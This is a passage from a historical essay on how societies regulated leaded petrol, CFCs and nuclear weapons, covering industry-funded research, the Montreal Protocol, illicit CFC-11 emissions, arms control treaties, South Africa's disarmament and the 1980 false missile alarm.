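In petrol engines of 1920, some of the fuel often exploded before the flame from the spark reached it. This fault, called knock, wasted power and damaged the engine. In December 1921 Midgley found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid chemists already knew was poisonous, prevented knock at a dose of roughly one part in 1,250. He knew that alcohol also worked, but it required a much larger dose and anyone could distil it, whereas General Motors could patent the use of lead. *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* (Kovarik, 2005) shows that the company's researchers had praised alcohol blends before its representatives told the public that lead had no real rival.

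Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. The next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market the lead additive. In late October 1924, lead poisoning killed five of the 49 men who worked in a unit at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery, and about 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). Workers had already died at other plants. After the Bayway deaths, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. Midgley, who had needed weeks of rest to recover from lead poisoning the year before, washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters.

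The US Surgeon General, head of the federal Public Health Service, called a conference in May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of experts investigated. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson argued that exhaust fumes would expose whole cities to lead. Henderson had predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly all petrol would contain lead before the public noticed.

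The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. Some garage workers carried extra lead in their bodies, but the committee found no clear case of poisoning from leaded petrol. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, provided that the industry followed safety rules. It also warned that less obvious diseases might appear after longer exposure and asked for publicly funded research to look for them. Congress never paid for this research. Sales resumed in 1926, and within about ten years some 90 per cent of US petrol contained lead.

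In 1925 the harm was foreseeable, hardly anyone depended on leaded petrol yet, and its seller had taken it off the market. By Collingridge's reasoning, this was the easiest time to stop. However, the committee could not have detected the main harm, because it studied grown men for a few months and the worst effects developed slowly in children.

For the next four decades Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont, which manufactured the additive, paid for most of the research on its safety. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, directed the work at the University of Cincinnati. He argued that people had always absorbed some lead, that the body got rid of it, and that nobody came to harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. US health officials now follow up young children at 3.5 micrograms. Kehoe concluded that lead in the body was natural because he had found a good deal of it in Mexican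 villagers who lived far from traffic, but those villagers cooked and ate from lead-glazed pottery.

Jerome Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, describes how this argument shifted the burden of proof to critics, who had to demonstrate harm before anyone would restrict the product. Hardly any of them had the money to look for it. When Ethyl asked in 1958 to put more lead in petrol, the Public Health Service agreed, although its advisers regretted that nobody had done the studies the 1926 committee wanted.

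Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring minute amounts of lead to work out the age of the Earth when he found that lead from the air and his equipment contaminated every sample. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he estimated that a typical American had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in the blood. Kehoe had taken the common level to be normal because by then there was nobody unexposed to compare with. Patterson and two colleagues later measured lead in old layers of Greenland snow and found that it had risen more than 200-fold since ancient times, most steeply after 1940. He lost his funding from the oil industry and the Public Health Service, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

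The first decisive step against lead was meant to protect catalytic converters and had little to do with Patterson or with children. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut other exhaust gases by about 90 per cent. They planned to use these converters, which lead ruins, so the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered larger filling stations to stock unleaded petrol from July 1974. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now favoured unleaded fuel.

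In 1973 the EPA also issued a rule, on health grounds, that cut the lead in the remaining petrol. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule by five votes to four. *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest and colleagues, 1983) reported that Americans' average blood lead had fallen by 37 per cent over those years, closely tracking the fall in leaded petrol sales. In 1985 the EPA ordered a further cut of about 90 per cent in the lead content of leaded petrol, and it let refiners trade unused allowances so that those with modern plant could cut lead first. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

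Most poorer countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign with governments and companies to end its use. Innospec, by then the main remaining maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for road vehicles, in July 2021. Many small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel.

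### Lost IQ points

In *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022), Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated how much childhood lead exposure had lowered Americans' IQ. They used blood tests from national health surveys, which began to cover lead in 1976, and estimated young children's levels back to 1940 from records of leaded petrol consumption. They then combined these levels with the number of people of each age alive in 2015 and a relation between childhood blood lead and IQ from earlier studies.

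Researchers estimate that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015, over half the population, had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children. They also estimate that lead lowered the population's combined IQ by about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points per person. The average loss was nearly six points among people born in the late 1960s.

These figures include lead from old paint, water pipes and food cans as well as petrol, because a blood test does not show where the lead came from. The estimates for children born before the mid-1970s also assume that blood lead followed petrol consumption as closely in 1950 as it did later. The link to IQ comes from studies that followed children rather than from experiments, and children with more lead in their blood were often disadvantaged in other ways too. But researchers have found the link in several countries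 after adjusting for family circumstances. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Bruce Lanphear and colleagues, 2005) pooled seven studies with 1,333 children. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms went with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a rise from 10 to 20 with a further loss of only 1.9. The first few micrograms therefore seem to do the most damage, at levels far below the one Kehoe considered safe.

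A loss of three IQ points is impossible to notice in a single child, so a doctor in 1965 could have examined every pupil in a school and found nobody who looked poisoned.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Midgley's team identified a CFC that was neither toxic nor flammable, and in 1930 he demonstrated this by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. This time the demonstration was sound, since the gas was safe to breathe at ordinary concentrations. CFCs and similar compounds were later used in air conditioning, firefighting foam and hairspray, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

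CFCs do their harm in the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. An ozone molecule consists of three oxygen atoms, and CFCs destroy it as follows:

1. CFCs barely react with anything near the ground and do not wash out in rain, so over several years air currents carry them into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
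3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. A loose oxygen atom then frees the chlorine to attack again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

One chlorine atom from a CFC can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked this out in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974). Industry was then making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year. The gases last for decades in the atmosphere, so much of the damage from CFCs already sold was still to come.

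Although nobody had measured any loss of ozone, consumers began to avoid aerosols, and Johnson Wax, a large American manufacturer, gave up CFC propellants in 1975. The United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway brought in similar bans. Manufacturers could switch to pump sprays or to propellants such as butane, which were often cheaper.

CFCs had no such easy replacement in refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronic parts, and growth in these uses had cancelled most of the saving by the mid-1980s. Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences had lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in its 1979 report to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, had wound down its search for substitutes around 1980.

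In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported, in *Large Losses of Total Ozone in Antarctica*, that October ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted such a loss. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software that processed the data had marked them as probable errors.

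The models had left out the polar clouds. Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps very cold air over Antarctica. Clouds form in this air, and reactions on their particles turn harmless chlorine compounds back into active ones, which attack ozone when sunlight returns in spring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) gives a similar account of how cloud particles and the vortex combine.

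### The Montreal Protocol

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere announced their first findings, which firmly linked the ozone hole to chlorine. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

The first version of the treaty required richer countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent and finally by half within about ten years. Poorer countries had ten years longer. Rowland and others said at once that this would not stop chlorine from building up. But the negotiators had made the treaty easy to tighten. Panels of scientists and engineers report to the parties at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can then bring forward the cuts for chemicals already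 on the list without sending the treaty back to national parliaments. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their own date to 1996. Poorer countries stopped in 2010, apart from small exemptions.

The treaty also barred trade in CFCs, and later in products that contained them, with countries that had not joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett considers this the treaty's most important provision. Without it, a manufacturer could have moved its factory to a country outside the treaty and sold CFCs to everyone else. The ban also meant that each new member shrank the market open to non-members, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined.

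Trade measures alone did not persuade China and India, which were large enough to supply their own markets. They joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer ones the extra cost of complying. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier periods, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that $1.23 to $1.69 billion was needed, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. The previous three-year sum was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

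Some of that money now goes towards correcting a side effect of the treaty. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali in 2016, the parties extended the treaty to HFCs, aiming to cut their use by 80 per cent by 2047. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

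### Illicit CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol ended most use of CFCs, but anyone with a modest chemical plant can still make them. In *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by half after 2012. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although countries were reporting almost no production, and traced the likely source to eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternative.

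Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to attribute an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces (*Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*, 2019). China inspected factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019 world CFC-11 emissions had returned roughly to their earlier level.

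Detection was possible because stations can measure CFC-11 from hundreds of miles away. But Rigby and colleagues could account for only about half of the global rise, because large parts of the world have no suitable station nearby. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed building more stations, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on how to run them or on new measures against illegal trade.

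### Ending use and repairing damage

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of the substances that the treaty first set out to remove, but the ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs already released stay in the air for so long. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

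The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had hardly changed between the two years, but the polar vortex was unusually strong in 2026. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated in NOAA's announcement that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

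An exemption in the treaty could delay the ozone layer's recovery. Manufacturers may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, because negotiators expected this use to shrink and to leak very little. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent of the material escapes, against an assumed 0.5 per cent. The researchers calculate that this could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, until 2073. Without the delay, their date would be about 2066, while the UN assessment gives 2040, so they probably measure recovery differently, and the length of the delay is more informative here than the date.

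The ozone layer will recover without further help, but the skin cancers caused by its depletion take a long time to develop. Harry Slaper and colleagues (1996), in *Estimates of Ozone Depletion and Skin Cancer Incidence*, calculated that even under the tightened treaty the skin cancer rate would peak some 60 years after the ozone minimum, at almost 10 per cent above normal. Without any controls, they expected the rate to quadruple by 2100.

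Lead in the air and blood fell within a few years of the cuts, much faster than chlorine in the stratosphere, but the damage to children's brains appears to be permanent. *The Effect of Chelation Therapy with Succimer on Neuropsychological Development in Children Exposed to Lead* (Walter Rogan and colleagues, 2001) describes a trial of 780 young children with raised blood lead, half of whom were given a drug that removes lead from the body. The drug lowered their blood lead, but three years later they scored no better than the other children on tests of thinking or behaviour. Lead also persists in the soil beside old roads and in the bones of people who grew up near them.

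### Why control of CFCs came sooner

The dates give a first impression that public health officials neglected lead for half a century, while governments dealt promptly with CFCs.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning by scientists | 1925 | 1974 |
| First national limits in the United States | 1973 | 1978 |
| End in the United States | 1996, for road vehicles | 1996, for most production |
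| End worldwide | 2021, for road vehicles | 2010, for most production |

But the United States began to restrict leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons within five years of each other and ended both in the same year. Much of the difference in how long it took to act after each warning therefore comes from the date of the warning. In 1925 the Surgeon General could call a conference but had no power to ban a fuel. By 1974 the country had an EPA, a Clean Air Act and a large environmental movement, and a first warning about leaded petrol that year might have led to action just as quickly as the warning about chlorofluorocarbons did.

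The availability of substitutes explains much of the difference in how quickly industries gave up CFCs. Aerosol makers had cheap alternatives and had to give up CFCs within four years of the warning, while refrigerator makers had no cheap alternatives and kept using CFCs for two decades. Availability explains less about lead, since alcohol could have replaced it from the start. It also depends partly on regulation. DuPont resumed its research on substitutes in 1986, when it expected limits on CFCs, and within a few years chemical companies developed replacements that they had called remote or too expensive.

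A ban is easier to enforce when there are few producers, and fewer than twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs. But a single company, Ethyl, sold all the tetraethyl lead in the United States until the late 1940s, and this did not bring controls any sooner. Having few producers probably helps whichever side they support. Ethyl depended almost entirely on its additive and could pay for the research that defended it. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company stood to sell the replacements.

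In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that this prospect led DuPont to support the treaty. The timing partly supports them. DuPont backed international limits in September 1986, a year before Montreal, but it opposed a complete phase-out until March 1988, when a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. Profit made it easier for the company to give way, but it seems to have needed the scientific evidence too. That evidence came largely from universities, NASA and NOAA, and producers did not control it to the extent that the lead industry controlled research in Kehoe's time.

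More visible harm did not always lead to faster restrictions. The refinery deaths were far more shocking than anything CFCs had done by 1978, but they made leaded petrol look like a factory safety problem that companies could solve with ventilation and protective clothing. The aerosol bans came before anyone had seen a hole in the ozone layer. The hole's discovery in 1985 probably hastened the later, more expensive cuts in CFCs, because satellite images of it were easy to understand and people already feared skin cancer.

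Outside the United States, geography probably mattered more than any of this. CFCs released in one country thin the ozone layer over every country, so rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for changes in India and China. The EPA estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty would bring Americans benefits worth trillions of dollars, mainly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of tens of billions. Exhaust from leaded petrol mostly harms people who live near the traffic, so governments that had already protected their own children gained little from its removal in Algiers or Jakarta. European and North American countries agreed to phase out leaded petrol at home in the 1998 Aarhus Protocol on Heavy Metals, but there was never a worldwide treaty to end its use.

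## Nuclear weapons, limited in use and spread but not abolished

The Montreal Protocol ended nearly all production of CFCs, whereas governments have only limited nuclear weapons. They moved tests underground and later mostly stopped them, and they have dismantled most of the warheads that existed in the 1980s. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than officials once feared, but the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though experts disagree about how much this is due to control.

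### From fission to Hiroshima

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei had split, a process Frisch named fission. If each splitting nucleus released two or more neutrons, these could split further nuclei and start a chain reaction.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw the military danger at once and asked colleagues in early 1939 to keep their neutron measurements secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and in April published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. But American physicists began to withhold papers in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers were missing, took this as a sign that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942.

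The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August, six years and eight months after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of nuclear fission. Alex Wellerstein's *Counting the Dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020) gives a range of 110,000 to 210,000 deaths.

The use of the atomic bomb in 1945 was quite controllable, but only by a handful of officials in the US government. In June a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited site first, and warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Four physicists advising the government replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. On 10 August President Truman forbade dropping a third bomb without his express permission.

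### The failure of international control

In March 1946 a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They reasoned that inspectors could not be sure of catching a country that diverted material from its own plants to make bombs. If no country was allowed to run such a plant, finding one in a country's hands would be a warning in itself.

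Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss inspection. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

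Neither half of Collingridge's dilemma explains this failure very well. Everyone knew what the bomb did, and entrenchment had hardly begun, since the United States had fewer than a dozen bombs. But each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and he might well have rejected any plan that let foreigners inspect it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. By 1960 the United States had more than 18,000 warheads, along with the laboratories, factories and air bases that depended on them.

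### Tests, nuclear states and warheads

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with two and a half times the force its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Over the next few years scientists found that milk and children's teeth contained fallout from nuclear tests, which gave voters in the testing countries a personal reason to oppose testing.

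In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because these are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to check, and the Soviets offered three. Underground testing continued for decades. Countries began signing a complete ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force because the United States, China and several others have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea was the only country to explode a nuclear device between 2001 and 2025.

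President Kennedy said in March 1963 that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 six countries had carried out nuclear explosions, and Israel had probably built weapons without testing them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

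Kennedy was warning of what would happen if efforts at control failed, so the lower count partly reflects their success. The main effort was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament, while all other members renounced the bomb and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The treaty was not the only reason so few countries built the bomb. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) lists about thirty countries that at least explored nuclear weapons. Some of them, such as Sweden, decided that a bomb would make them less safe. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop in the 1970s, which it could do because both relied on it for protection.

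The number of warheads also fell by about five-sixths, from a peak of more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The 1987 INF Treaty eliminated a category of American and Soviet missiles, and START I in 1991 required large cuts in long-range weapons.

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, which gives too favourable an impression. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), at the Federation of American Scientists, count 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles, including 3,912 on missiles or at bomber bases, and about 2,400 more that are retired and awaiting dismantlement. SIPRI, a peace research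 institute in Stockholm, attributes the fall in the total entirely to the dismantling of retired American and Russian warheads, and thinks new warheads will probably soon outnumber those dismantled.

### After New START

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russian officials then said they would keep to its main limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

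Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described no progress in the talks. According to the Russian newspaper, Washington had declined Moscow's offer to keep the treaty's limits because it wanted a better agreement that included China. China has resisted joint talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

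In March President Macron announced that France, which New START never covered, would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

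Both countries could deploy more warheads without building new missiles by putting more on each missile, and the United States could also reactivate empty launchers (The Washington Times, 2026). There was little sign in the spring of a rush to do so. In May, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimated Russia's arsenal at about 4,400 warheads, slightly more than the year before. It also found that the large increase in Russia's shorter-range weapons that the Pentagon had predicted five years earlier had not happened. So far the expiry has mainly left each side without assurance about what the other will do.

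### South Africa's dismantlement

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the country had secretly made six bombs and taken them apart. The bombs used the gun design, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another.

De Klerk had ordered an end to the programme soon after taking office in 1989. Technicians closed the programme's enrichment plant, removed the uranium from the bombs and melted it down, and destroyed the other parts. They finished in 1991, the year South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Officials later destroyed most of the technical documents. International inspectors compared the plant's production records with the uranium in storage and found no evidence that South Africa had hidden enough uranium for a bomb.

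The circumstances were unusually favourable. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its diplomatic isolation. It may also have been reluctant to leave bombs to the African National Congress, which was likely to win a free election.

Even so, South Africa gave up only the weapons, keeping much of the uranium under inspection, and the people who had run the programme still had their expertise. In 2004 police arrested businessmen, some with ties to the old enrichment programme, over equipment for Libya's attempt to enrich uranium.

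### Whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) dispute the common claim that nuclear disarmament could never be permanent because nobody can uninvent the bomb. They separate explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people acquire by practice and pass on in person. If making bombs depends on tacit knowledge, and nobody makes one for perhaps two generations, the skill may be lost even though the textbooks survive. A country that wanted the bomb again would then have to go through something like the original invention.

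Much of their evidence comes from the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first bombs. As MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996), the first plans, made in 1942, provided for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists, their assistants and five secretaries, because the physics already seemed clear. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

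Most of the unexpected work was engineering. Plutonium from reactors turned out to emit too many stray neutrons for a gun design, so the staff had to compress a plutonium core with a shell of high explosive that detonated on every side at almost the same moment. They needed new ways to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, new detonators, and cameras fast enough to film the result.

Copying the bomb took at least as long as inventing it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the Nagasaki bomb, but the Soviet team still needed four years. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, but it took five years. Its engineers filled gaps between the explosive blocks with adhesive tape. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistani engineers spent several years getting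 to work.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers said a newcomer with a suitable physics degree took about five years to become useful. One had tried and failed to put everything he knew into a secret textbook.

The authors themselves point out several weaknesses in this evidence. Every country that copied the bomb also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the dates do not show how long the design work alone would have taken. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to pass on. Weapons designers also had a motive to stress their own judgement, because they were arguing against a ban on testing. (Those who favoured a ban agreed with them about tacit knowledge, however.)

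The Nth Country Experiment is a more direct objection. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how, in the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design to produce a credible one from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had an implosion design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. But they never had to build anything. When they needed an experiment, they described it on paper and the staff told them what the result would have been.

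Today a government can also buy equipment that Los Alamos had to invent. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies in the 1980s, but by 1991 it still lacked enough enriched uranium and a finished design. A shortage of skilled staff was one of its main problems. This suggests that buying equipment saves less time than expected, though Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also delayed the programme.

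The simplest bombs are probably the hardest to uninvent. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people who took short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, as they say South Africa did to some extent. Countries with nuclear power stations would also keep some of the relevant skills. Every later team would know that a bomb is possible and which designs work, which nobody knew in 1942.

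Losing the skill would therefore delay rearmament without preventing it. The delay could still be useful, since other countries would have longer to notice and respond. But the delay would also weaken one proposal for keeping the peace after disarmament, in which countries deter each other by being able to rebuild their weapons quickly. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes the analyst Christopher Ford, who warns that relearning bomb design after a long break could be terribly hard.

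Permanent disarmament may not require people to forget how to build nuclear weapons. History News Network's *Can the Nuclear Genie Be Put Back In the Bottle?* argues that people abandoned most old technologies because they were no longer worth using. Abandoning nuclear weapons would mean dismantling much more than the warheads. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs, and considers disarmament harder to reverse the more of that system a country takes apart.

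### The false alarm of 3 June 1980

Near misses make it less clear that the absence of nuclear war since 1945 shows governments have these weapons under control. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, describes one of the best documented.

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. His staff telephoned NORAD, the warning centre in Colorado that supplied the data, and learned that its satellites and radars had detected nothing. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles on their way, while screens at the Pentagon showed a separate attack from submarines. Officers at the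 three command posts conferred, decided that there was no attack, and told the crews to shut down their engines.

The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. NORAD continuously sent test messages to check that its lines were working. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers then traced the fault, changed the test messages and added a check for errors.

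The officers correctly consulted independent sensors, but the alarm came from a feature meant to make the system more reliable. Scott Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, argues from such incidents that adding safeguards to a complicated system can create new ways for it to fail. The officers also might not have dismissed the warning so readily during a crisis, when they were expecting an attack.

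### Deterrence, institutions and luck

Kenneth Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) gives the classic argument for deterrence. Waltz argues that a few warheads that survived a first strike could destroy the attacker's cities, so no leader can expect to gain by attacking, and even reckless governments become careful. Consistent with this, the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, despite confrontations over Berlin and Cuba.

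Deterrence explains less well why nuclear states have held back in wars against countries without the bomb. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although North Vietnam had none. Nina Tannenwald (2007), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, attributes this restraint largely to a growing belief that using them was unacceptable. John Mueller (1988), in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, doubts that nuclear weapons did much to prevent another world war, since the victors of 1945 had little desire for one anyway.

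Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war. At the height of the crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped talk him out of it. Other Soviet officers have disputed parts of this story. *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) argues that historians and officials become overconfident when they credit crisis management for every safe outcome.

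The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. Deterrence discourages deliberate attacks, but it cannot stop a computer chip from failing. It also gives a government that believes it is under attack a reason to act quickly. Deterrence may have prevented a deliberate war, and luck may have helped prevent an accidental one.

The record since 1945 alone is not enough to determine how large either contribution was. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

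| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

So the record is good evidence against a constant risk of 5 per cent a year. It hardly helps distinguish an annual risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent, although a 1 per cent risk would make a war within the next century more likely than not. The real risk has also varied, and was presumably much higher in October 1962 than in an ordinary month.

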